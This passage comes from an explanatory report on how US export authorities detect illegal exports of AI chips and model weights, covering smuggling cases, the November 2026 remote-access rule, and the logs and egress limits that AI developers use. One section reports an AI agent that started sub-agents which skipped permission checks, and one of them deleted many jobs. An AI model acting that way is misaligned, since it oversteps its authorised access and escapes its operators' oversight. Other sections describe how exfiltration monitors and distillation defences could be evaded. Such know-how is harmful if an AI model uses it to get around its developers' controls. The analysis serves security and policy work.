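Lawyers and researchers complain that BIS is hiring people to punish mistakes while doing less to help exporters avoid them. Sheppard Mullin points out that the request includes nothing to reduce the licensing backlog or improve guidance. The firm also mentions reports that BIS told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants.

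The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026) that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties had risen. It repeated the criticism in November in *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), which proposes four steps to keep the burden of compliance manageable as BIS concentrates on enforcement and engages less with industry.

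BIS's 2026 request also listed teaching US businesses how to secure critical technologies among agents' duties. But a company that wants to know whether its model needs a license has to ask Export Administration, which has been slow to answer. According to Warren's letter, the average license application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023.

More money might not fix this. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Kessler has insisted on personally examining nearly every license application, and hiring more licensing officers would not remove that bottleneck. Additions to the Entity List also depend on senior officials. Warren wrote that BIS had added no companies to the list since October 2025, and she cited a report that BIS had held back more than 100 that officials considered security risks. The list is one of the few controls that still apply to unpublished weights, so companies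 left off it can generally receive those weights without a license.

Poor guidance would probably do more damage with weights than with chips. Chip makers have lawyers who have dealt with BIS for decades, whereas a small AI company or university laboratory may never have applied for a license. BIS said in its 2026 request that Export Enforcement depends especially on help from industry and academia, but a developer that doesn't know its weights are controlled won't report that someone has sent them abroad.

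## How BIS detects illegal exports of goods and chips

BIS detects illegal exports mainly by comparing records. A company that ships goods has to describe them to the government, hire a carrier, collect payment and deliver to an address, so a smuggler often has to falsify several records that different people keep. Illegal exports of AI chips are still hard to detect, because the chips are small and valuable, and buyers in most countries can own them legally.

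Suppose a US distributor sells 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, to a data center company in Malaysia. The buyer secretly plans to send the servers on to China without the required license.

### Records of a shipment

For most shipments worth more than $2,500, and for those that need a license, the exporter must file an electronic declaration before the goods leave. The declaration names the seller, the buyer and any known intermediary, and gives the destination, quantity, value and product code. For controlled items it also gives the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and license details. BIS analysts can search the declarations for odd patterns, such as a six-month-old company buying more servers than the largest data centers in its country.

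But the declaration is the exporter's own account. In the Malaysian example, every entry could be true, because the servers are going to Malaysia first and the distributor may not know the rest of the plan. Other smugglers lie. In a Texas case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a company and its owner admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, using false shipping papers. Prosecutors said people in the same network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

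US export declarations cover only goods that leave the United States. Manufacturers assemble many AI servers in places such as Taiwan and Mexico and ship them directly to customers elsewhere. A later shipment from Malaysia to China doesn't require a US declaration either. BIS may have authority over both kinds of shipment, but it has to learn about them from companies or foreign governments.

License records reveal more because applicants state who will use the item and for what. They also let BIS notice when a buyer it has turned down tries again through another seller. But until November 2026, selling advanced chips to a genuinely Malaysian company did not require a license in practice, so the sale in the example would have left no license record.

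BIS also expects exporters to check buyers against government screening lists, including the Entity List. These checks catch listed companies that keep their names and addresses, but a company newly registered to receive one order won't be on any list.

Freight and bank records can show where goods went after their first destination. If 100 servers arrive in Malaysia and a shipment of the same weight leaves for Hong Kong two days later, an investigator has good reason to ask questions. A payment from a company in Shenzhen for an order placed in Kuala Lumpur is also suspicious, and US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department. But foreign companies often hold the most useful records, and they can ignore a US subpoena. The records are also more useful for investigating a known suspect than for finding one, because ordinary trade produces huge numbers of similar documents.

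Customs officers at the border can hold a shipment, open it and compare the contents with the declaration. They could have caught the Texas network's false labels this way, but they would have found nothing wrong with the servers bound for Malaysia. They also have time to open only a small share of outgoing shipments.

People with inside knowledge can fill these gaps by tipping off BIS. A warehouse worker may have seen the servers being repacked, and a competitor may know that a buyer has no building with enough electricity to run them. Chip makers and server companies are well placed to notice these signs, but they also earn money from the sale. Even an honest company may hesitate to report a large customer on suspicion alone.

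### What an end-use check can verify

BIS can also send someone to do an end-use check. GAO describes two kinds: a pre-license check, which happens while BIS is considering an application, and a post-shipment verification, which happens after the goods have shipped. By GAO's count, BIS completed 1,033 end-use checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, an increase of 46 percent. The 2023 total is still only about four checks a day across all controlled items and countries.

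An officer on a pre-license check can find out whether the buyer exists, has suitable premises and gives a believable account of its plans. On a later visit, an officer can count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the seller's records. If the Malaysian company had already sent its servers to China, an unannounced visit would probably reveal that they were gone.

Visits announced in advance are easier to defeat. In 2026, a grand jury indicted three people in the largest recent chip case, which Kessler described to Congress as a "multi-billion dollar scheme" to divert servers through Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors after the real ones had gone to China. An officer could catch this by switching the machines on and reading their serial numbers electronically, but that takes time, technical skill and the owner's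 cooperation. Even a careful inspection shows only where the servers are that day.

BIS also needs the host government's consent, and China has often delayed or refused checks. In response, BIS adopted a policy in 2022 for companies whose governments prevent checks. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start the process of putting the company on its Unverified List, which limits what the company can receive without extra paperwork. After another 60 days, BIS would move to put the company on the Entity List. This gives Chinese companies a reason to press their government to allow checks, but it does little about a shell company that expects to close within months.

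Friendly governments don't always help much either. In *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, Singapore's home affairs minister, Shanmugam, told a member of parliament that Singapore enforces only its own laws, not other countries' export controls. He added that the United States had not approached Singapore with information about the involvement of Singapore companies or people in a US indictment.

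Singapore has prosecuted one server case under its own laws. The charges include fraud and money laundering, and the defendants include three Aperia Group companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). The Taipei Times (2026) reported that the servers, which may have contained advanced Nvidia chips, went from Singapore to Malaysia, but that their final destination was unclear. Singapore's prosecutors can bring a fraud case without tracing the servers to China, whereas a US export case would usually depend on where they went.

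### The Megaspeed inquiry

BIS used several of these methods on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal* (Bragg, 2026) cites an Associated Press figure of more than $4.8 billion in chip purchases by Megaspeed over roughly two years. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals, which may include orders that Nvidia never delivered.

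The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the government's account of the Megaspeed investigation. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

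The interview shows that an officer can be sure of little after a visit. Bragg reports that Alice Huang formally resigned soon after another company bought Megaspeed in November 2023, though employees told the Wall Street Journal that she kept running Megaspeed. Singapore barred her from the country in February 2026, after its police concluded that she had given officials inaccurate information and played down her role.

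The reason the case left BIS is disputed. The New York Times, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), reported that Nvidia's general counsel had emailed the investigators to ask about the inquiry and told them that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Some agents thought this could taint the case, and unnamed current and former officials said the case moved to the Justice Department to avoid that risk. The joint statement doesn't mention the email.

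Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline compiled mostly from news reports, adds details that favor Kessler. BIS staff declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book". According to the timeline, Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and said it received "limited information or assistance". As of December 1, 2026, there were no public charges against Megaspeed.

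BIS detects illegal exports of goods and chips through shipping records, inspections, and reports from companies and informants. Exporters must file details of many shipments in the Automated Export System, including the item, its value, and the recipient. BIS can search these filings for suspicious buyers or routes, and customs officers can detain shipments at the border. BIS also conducts end-use checks abroad, in which officials visit a recipient to confirm that the goods arrived and are being used as declared. In China, these visits require the cooperation of the Ministry of Commerce. Other leads come from banks that report suspicious transactions, companies that disclose their own violations, and tips.

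Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed smuggled chips, that Alice Huang was a spy, or that the affair influenced a sale or the investigation. The timeline is more useful than these allegations for judging BIS. BIS's monitoring identified Megaspeed as suspicious in 2024, but Nvidia did not add the company to its "no sell" list until June 2025, and the case has led to no public charge about two years after it opened.

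### Penalties and prosecutions

Kessler told Congress that total penalties for export violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. These totals are higher than the fiscal-year figures from BIS and Peters, probably because Kessler used calendar years or counted more kinds of payment. The joint statement calls this an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration, which is misleading because penalties were low in 2024 and the Seagate settlement alone, reached under Biden in 2023, was nearly as large as the 2025 total.

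Annual penalty totals are a poor measure of detection because they depend heavily on a few huge cases. Penalties also come late. The $252 million Applied Materials settlement was for what Kessler called the illegal transshipment of chip-making equipment, which had gone through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, several years earlier.

Applied Materials was also easier to investigate than a smuggling ring because it is a US company with real offices, years of sales records and good reasons to answer a subpoena. Similar advantages probably helped investigators in the cases against Cadence and Bosch, which involved software. By contrast, the people behind a shell company in Malaysia can abandon it as soon as the servers have left.

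Criminal cases are a better measure of how well BIS and the Justice Department catch smugglers. According to the joint statement, six investigations since the start of the second Trump administration have led to charges against 17 defendants, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. That is a substantial amount for an agency with BIS's resources. But the charges may not lead to convictions, and the multibillion-dollar server case probably accounts for much of the value. A few large investigations could produce a high total even if most smaller smugglers went undetected.

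### How many chips get through

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to work from indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals, and guess how much they have missed.

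At roughly $30,000 a chip, 140,000 chips would be worth about $4.2 billion. The charges in the six US investigations are of a similar order of magnitude, but they cover several years, while the estimate covers one. Even if the periods matched, I would be wary of inferring that the authorities eventually find a large share of the smuggling.

At the same rough price, Megaspeed's $4.8 billion in purchases would amount to about 160,000 chips, more than the think tank's central estimate for all of 2024. If investigators proved that a large share of those chips went to China, the true total for recent years would probably be toward the upper end of the range. But one of the most prominent suspected cases would not be smuggling if the chips stayed where they were supposed to be.

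The presence of advanced chips in China is also becoming weaker evidence of a crime. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would deny licenses for certain chips and introduced case-by-case review. The US government has decided to let China buy some chips, including Nvidia's H200, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the H200's license terms are hard to audit and enforce. An investigator who finds H200s in a Chinese data center now has to work out which ones arrived under a license.

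Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used over the internet about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips housed in an Indonesian data center. It adds that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Estimates of smuggling would not include any of these chips, because they never entered China.

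Much of this was legal. As of January 2026, BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries remote access* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would have given BIS explicit authority over remote access.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS restricted remote access in November 2026 without waiting for that bill to become law. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the new rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The timing supports this, since BIS released the rule three days after Jensen Huang resigned. But concern about remote access was much older, and Morrison Foerster notes that people in the industry had expected some of the changes. Unusually, BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*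 (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

The first main provision requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The 800 chips in the Malaysian example would just exceed it if the data center rented all of them to Chinese companies. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would total about seven times the threshold.

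BIS counts linked data centers together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips among several buildings that work as one system. There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products an online store shows. Data centers that were already selling significant computing power to these customers have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions".

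The second provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Chips for companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions and tighter controls, and some foreign chip designers will find it harder to show that their chips fall outside the controls.

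The license requirement for the five countries may be the most useful change for detection. The distributor in the example would have to tell BIS about the Malaysian buyer before shipping, and BIS could visit the buyer before deciding whether to grant the license. Under the earlier system, BIS might not have looked at the sale until the servers were in China. By adding the requirement, BIS in effect accepted that declarations, screening lists and occasional visits were not enough to control the risk in these countries.

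The rule is weaker evidence that BIS failed to enforce the law on remote access, because the law itself was unclear. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes industry confusion about whether this requirement still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did not confirm that it did until it issued guidance on May 31, 2026, about a year later. Morrison Foerster says the new rule also makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier data centers that served Chinese customers remotely were legal. A company charged over one of these data centers could reasonably cite BIS's earlier position on cloud services.

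Enforcing the new control on data centers will be harder than checking a shipment. The rule covers changes of use, so an operator in Thailand could break it by signing up a new Chinese customer, even if no chip moves. An officer who visited the building could match every server's serial number and still miss the violation. To find it, BIS would need the operator's contracts and usage records and would have to establish who ultimately owned each large customer.

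## How a transfer of model weights could be detected

A person can send model weights abroad over the internet without filing an export declaration, one of the main records BIS uses to find suspicious shipments of goods. The best evidence of the transfer is usually in the computer logs of the company that holds the weights, or of its cloud provider. BIS will probably learn of the transfer only if the company, the cloud provider or an informant decides to tell the government.

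### The gap in export declarations

The Foreign Trade Regulations require declarations for exports of physical goods but exclude "electronic transmissions and intangible transfers", according to eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online copy of its commerce regulations. The exclusion applies even if the transfer needs a BIS license. A company with a license to send its weights to a partner in Japan could let the partner download them without the company filing a declaration. If it shipped the same weights on a hard drive, it would have to file one, however little the drive was worth.

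Honest export declarations for goods help BIS analysts learn what normal trade looks like, but BIS has no similar records for weights. It can't tell from its own data how many US companies send weights to Malaysia, how often they send them or who receives them. Declarations for downloads could provide this information, though they would catch few thieves, who are unlikely to file them. License applications would also fill some of the gap, but exporters can now send most unpublished weights to most countries without a license, so they have little reason to apply.

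### File sizes and copying times

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the size of each weight, which is often one or two bytes. A model with 7 billion weights at 2 bytes each is therefore 14 gigabytes, or 112 gigabits, and takes 112 seconds to send over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second. The last column of the table shows the times if a company limits the connection to a hundredth of that speed.

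| Model | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 2 bytes each | 14 gigabytes | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours |
| 40 billion weights, 2 bytes each | 80 gigabytes | About 11 minutes | About 18 hours |
| 1 trillion weights, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | About 2.2 hours | About 9 days |

The smallest model weight files would not stand out on most networks. Two hours of 4K video uses about 14 gigabytes, and 80 gigabytes is the size of a large video game. A university laboratory might send bigger datasets to foreign colleagues every week. A terabyte leaving one employee's laptop in an afternoon would be much more noticeable, though companies routinely send backups of that size between data centers.

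A company that sells access to AI models normally sends out a lot of data. Suppose its models generate a trillion tokens a day, where a token is a piece of a word and averages about four characters. That is about 4 terabytes of text, so a stolen 1-terabyte file would increase the day's total by a quarter, which the company might attribute to heavy use.

Monitoring each server separately works better. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends out about 3.5 gigabytes of text a day. If the company blocked anything above that rate, a terabyte would take more than nine months to leave through that server, but a 14-gigabyte model would take four days. Limits on outbound data protect large models far better than small ones. The company also has to add up traffic across servers and over weeks, because many small transfers can amount to a whole model.

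### What developers say they monitor

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of the limits on outbound data that it introduced in May 2025 as part of ASL-3, a set of stronger protections for its more capable models. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the size of the weights helps the defender. If data can leave only slowly, a thief needs a long time to send them, which gives security systems a chance to detect and block the unusual traffic.

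Anthropic called these controls "preliminary". It expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights unnoticed, even for someone who had broken deep into its systems. In its full ASL-3 report, the company conceded that its first attempt would almost certainly have flaws.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the limits as one of ten controls for protecting weights. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. Other controls block copies to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter and reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if the person has valid credentials. The company also collects security logs in one place and uses software to look for anomalies. These logs could matter to BIS as much as the barriers do, because a record of who asked for the weights, who approved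 the request and where the copy went is about the closest thing a digital transfer has to shipping papers.

OpenAI took a somewhat different approach, at least in what it has made public. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's internal systems were "deny-by-default", meaning they could not connect to the internet without approval. OpenAI had also isolated parts of its infrastructure from outside networks and restricted information about each project to the staff working on it. Under a deny-by-default rule, an unapproved connection is suspicious no matter how little data it carries, so the rule should protect a small model about as well as a large one.

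Outsiders can't easily check how well any of this works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report, points out that Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls and did not identify the six. Anthropic has good reason to hide weaknesses from thieves, but the redactions mean that nobody can estimate from public information how likely the company is to notice a theft.

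Some stronger measures are still being developed. In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic said that it had built prototypes of isolated computing environments and planned to run models in some of them soon. In May it had been skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, which might help expose stolen data disguised as a model's answers. By January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage by insiders. That goal suggests that its records were still incomplete in October.

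A company that discovers an illegal transfer generally doesn't have to report it to BIS, although BIS can make reporting a condition of a license. The company can report its own possible violation through a voluntary self-disclosure, which BIS usually rewards with a lower penalty. A company whose weights were stolen may not have violated anything, in which case a lower penalty gives it no reason to report the theft. It may also worry that BIS will start asking about its own compliance.

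### Weights posted in public

A public posting is the easiest transfer to notice, because anyone who follows new model releases can see it. The hosting site also has a record of which account uploaded the file and when. If the posting was unauthorized, the developer's engineers can download the file and compare it with their own copy. File-sharing networks are harder to investigate, because users send pieces of the file directly to one another and no single company has a complete log.

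Hosting sites have no general duty to tell BIS about uploads, but BIS analysts can check public sites themselves. Often they will find nothing illegal, because the EAR's exclusion for published material generally covers weights that the developer chose to release. If a thief posted the weights, thousands of people may have copies by the time anyone complains. The site can take the file down and give investigators its records of the uploader, but it can't retrieve the copies.

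Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public and that export controls work only "at the right chokepoints". Detection is useful only before the upload, when usually only the developer knows that it is planned.

### Downloads by customers and partners

Some developers let customers run a model on their own machines. A bank might want this because it can't send its clients' records to another company. The developer, or the cloud provider that stores the files, can log which account downloaded the weights, when, and from what network address. A download from an unexpected country, or through the account of an employee who had left the bank, would be suspicious. But network addresses are weak evidence of location, because people can route their traffic through another country.

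The developer's log ends when the customer has the file. If a customer in Singapore then gives a copy to a company in Shanghai, the developer may not know about the second transfer and so couldn't report it. The only records may belong to the two foreign companies, and both would have good reasons to keep quiet.

An end-use check would also reveal less about weights than about chips, because a customer that has given away a copy of the weights still has its own copy where it is supposed to be. The officer could ask for access logs, but the customer could have edited them.

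### Copies to a foreign office or cloud region

Launching a new model can involve many large, legitimate transfers of its weights. Developers copy weights to several cloud regions (groups of data centers in one area) to serve more users, and often to more than one provider's data centers. Anthropic, for example, offers its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly.

Both the developer and the cloud provider can log transfers of model weights, but an illegal transfer might look like routine work, with an authorized engineer using an approved tool to send a file to the company's own storage. To spot the violation, a reviewer would need to know which country the storage was in, whether those weights needed a license to go there, and who had the decryption key, since a properly encrypted backup is often not an export. Security staff may not know the export rules, and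 the company's export lawyers may never see the log. Software that blocks copies to unapproved countries is probably more reliable than asking either group to review transfers afterward.

Cloud providers have no general duty to tell BIS when a customer moves a large file, and they usually can't tell whether an encrypted file contains weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made some of them ask customers about their export plans, but BIS has repealed it. Even that rule would have given BIS little data on routine transfers of weights. The rule's main license exception required exporters to send BIS a certification from the buyer for very large chip orders, but not for weights.

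Companies may volunteer some of their plans to BIS in advance. In a document on OpenAI for Countries, its program of partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI said it was talking to the US officials who oversee export controls. BIS could learn from such conversations where a company intends to put its models, but they would be less useful for finding a copy the company didn't know about.

### Copying by an employee

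If an employee copies weights without permission, the company may be able to tell from its logs who opened the file, on which device, and where the data went. Opening the file without a work reason, or making a large copy just before resigning, would be suspicious. Requiring a second person's approval also creates a witness.

Employees who work with the weights every day are the best placed to copy them and the hardest to catch. In its February report, Anthropic defined "sophisticated insiders" as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. It said that ASL-3 was not designed to stop them. Some of its controls might catch them anyway, but the company does not promise this.

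If a deemed export consists of a foreign researcher opening a controlled file at the office with the company's permission, the access log entry looks like any other employee's. To identify a violation, the company would have to compare the log with its records of employees' nationalities and then with the license rules. BIS has neither the log nor the personnel records.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, can make internal records less reliable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared, a clue that copying a file would not have left. Limits on outbound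 data might still have stopped a large copy, but the company would have had no record of what the agent was trying to do.

ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI found an audio recorder on September 30, 2026, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company used its own AI models to help trace the device, concluded that one of its engineers had planted it, fired him and told the FBI.

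The criminal complaint states that security footage from September showed the engineer about six times near the room, which he had no authority to use. The company then put a camera in the room, which recorded him checking behind the television. Officers arrested him on October 9. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

OpenAI found this device because it was a physical object left in the company's office. A person copying a file would not need to leave one. The company's internal evidence was unusually important because an outsider could not have told whether the engineer's job gave him a reason to be near the room. OpenAI took that evidence to the FBI, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations. They did not need to prove what he meant to do with any recordings, which the complaint leaves open. An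 export case over the same recordings would have required proof that he had captured controlled technology.

### Theft by intruders

When outsiders break in, the victim, its cloud provider and any security firm it has hired hold most of the evidence. Warning signs include a login from an unapproved location, unfamiliar software and a long, steady flow of outbound data. Skilled intruders may delete logs or make their activity look normal. An internet provider can see roughly how much data passed between two network addresses, but encryption normally hides the contents.

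Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect weights against most criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against governments with advanced hacking programs. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company believes no leading AI developer can yet defend against those governments. This seriously limits export enforcement, because a foreign government is one of the recipients US officials would most want to stop.

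The commentary gives several reasons why Anthropic expects theft of model weights to become harder to prevent. Developers are adding computing sites run by providers with uneven security, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can respond. Stricter checks on customers also make weights more attractive to steal, because a thief can use the model without those checks. An export control could have the same effect if it cut off legal access for people determined to get the model.

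In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that outsiders had reached some of its business systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the intruders were AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, and that they found ways into sales, personnel and IT systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that they got in through third-party software.

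Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). The agents had reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages, but not source code or weights.

The early detection is mildly encouraging, though Anthropic claimed to have noticed only part of the activity. The incident is weaker evidence of how well the company would detect a theft of weights, since it presumably guards them more closely than its sales records. Cathedral also wanted Anthropic to know what its agents had done and sent it a report, which a foreign intelligence service would not have done.

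Anthropic learned of an earlier incident from an outside tip in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models, and had used it to run models outside their assigned work. The flaw had been open for several weeks when the tip arrived, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, and nobody took any weights. If the flaw had exposed weights, several weeks would have been more than enough time to copy even a very large model over a fast connection.

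BIS might hear about a break-in only if the FBI sees a possible export-control issue. US intelligence agencies might also find stolen weights on a foreign network, though they could be reluctant to let BIS use the information in a public case. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a policy framework that would classify the unauthorized removal of certain weights as a "critical safety incident", but the EAR have no general rule that requires a victim to report such an incident to BIS.

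### Distillation

A foreign company can also acquire some of a model's abilities without the weights leaving the country, by distilling the model, which means training its own model on the original's answers. The new model has different weights and may be weaker overall. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

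Limits on outbound data are almost useless against distillation attacks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts such an attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make a model noticeably better at high-risk tasks, such as hacking or biology. Ten thousand transcripts of 10,000 words each would total about 600 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a 1-terabyte weights file. They would also leave through the same connection that the developer uses to answer its paying customers.

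The developer therefore has to look for patterns in how people use the model. Hundreds of new accounts sending similar prompts would be suspicious, but a careful company could spread its questions over accounts that each look normal. To connect those accounts, the developer has to keep records of what customers asked. The commentary reports that Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including for customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's stated reasons concern cyberattacks and biological weapons, though the same records could help it find distillation.

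Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, one of the models covered by the June 2026 order, it also has a smaller model paraphrase many of the passages Fable writes between actions. Anthropic tested these defenses by training other models on transcripts. The defenses clearly reduced how much those models improved at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

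The developer holds the evidence of distillation and has no general duty to give it to BIS. Distillation might not violate export controls anyway, given BIS's position on the use of hosted software.

Distillation also makes stolen weights harder to recognize. If a new Chinese model answers questions much like an American one, its developer may have stolen the American model's weights, distilled that model, or trained on its output that other people had posted online. Comparing the two weights files would usually show whether one was a direct copy, but the American company needs the Chinese file to do that, which it can easily get if the Chinese company publishes its weights. If the Chinese company offers the model only through its own servers, an investigator may have little to go on except the model's answers.

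## Gathering evidence and imposing penalties

Suppose BIS has sent a developer in Seattle an is-informed letter that requires a license to export one of its models to anyone abroad. A month after an engineer resigns, the developer's security staff find that someone used the engineer's account to copy the weights to a private cloud account, and they tell BIS. To punish the engineer, BIS has to collect records from several companies and prove what the file was, who sent it and where it went.

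### Records that BIS can demand

ECRA gives BIS broad powers to collect records. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, it can inspect the records of anyone subject to the act, question people under oath and issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. BIS can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, but if the recipient refuses to comply, it has to ask a federal court to order compliance. The court can punish further refusal as contempt.

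A witness can't use the privilege against self-incrimination to refuse to comply with BIS, but one who claims it can receive immunity, which limits how prosecutors can use the testimony. An agent who forces the engineer to explain the copying too early could therefore damage a later criminal case.

Exporters also have to keep records for BIS to inspect. BIS's *Part 762* applies this duty to exports of software and technology as well as goods. *§ 762.6 Period of retention* requires exporters to keep the records for five years from the export, any known reexport or diversion, or the end of the transaction, whichever is latest. If a company exports weights in 2027 and knows that the customer reexported them in 2029, it has to keep its records until 2034.

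The recordkeeping duty is useful when a company sells its weights abroad, because a sale leaves contracts, invoices and emails. It is less useful after a theft, because a developer that never meant to export anything could reasonably have deleted its access logs after a few months, and the thief is unlikely to have kept any records.

Agents can also work undercover. ECRA allows them to rent offices, set up companies and run them as real businesses. An agent could pose as a broker who wants to buy the weights, and the engineer's reply might reveal that the engineer has the file and is willing to break the law. This would not work if the engineer already had a trusted buyer.

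Other agencies may also hold evidence. ECRA requires certain federal officials to share relevant information with the agencies that enforce export controls, except where they must withhold it to protect intelligence or law enforcement sources. That exception could easily cover the most useful evidence about a foreign government's theft.

### Evidence that needs a court

The developer can voluntarily give BIS logs from its own systems. The engineer's private cloud account is harder to examine, because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what a provider can tell the government about a customer. With a subpoena, BIS could learn who opened the account, how they paid, and when and from which network addresses they logged in. BIS would generally need a court order to get more detailed activity records.

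In practice, BIS needs a search warrant to obtain the contents of the account, including the weights file. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime. The developer's logs would probably be enough to show this. But these warrants are for criminal investigations, so BIS generally can't get one if it only wants to impose a civil fine.

The engineer could delete the file before agents get a warrant, which might take days. While they apply for the warrant, agents can ask the provider to preserve a copy of the account for 90 days, and they can renew the request once.

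Agents also normally need a warrant to search the engineer's home or laptop. Customs officers can generally search a device at the border without one, though some courts require grounds for suspicion before a forensic examination. ECRA lets BIS seize controlled items "in any form", but seizing a laptop doesn't stop the engineer from using another copy of the weights.

ECRA also amended the federal wiretap law's list of crimes for which a judge can let agents intercept communications. An intercept could catch the engineer negotiating with a buyer, but only if agents learned of the plan in time.

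### Servers and suspects abroad

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers to produce data they control, even when they store it in another country. So if the engineer used an American company's cloud service, it would usually matter little whether the file was in Oregon or Ireland.

If a foreign provider has no presence in the United States, prosecutors usually have to ask the provider's government for help through a legal assistance treaty, which often takes months. China bars organizations there from giving locally stored data to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

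Prosecutors can charge suspects who are in China, but the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Suspects can be arrested only if they later travel to the United States or to a country willing to hand them over. BIS can fine suspects in their absence, but it may never collect the money.

### Proving that the file is the controlled model

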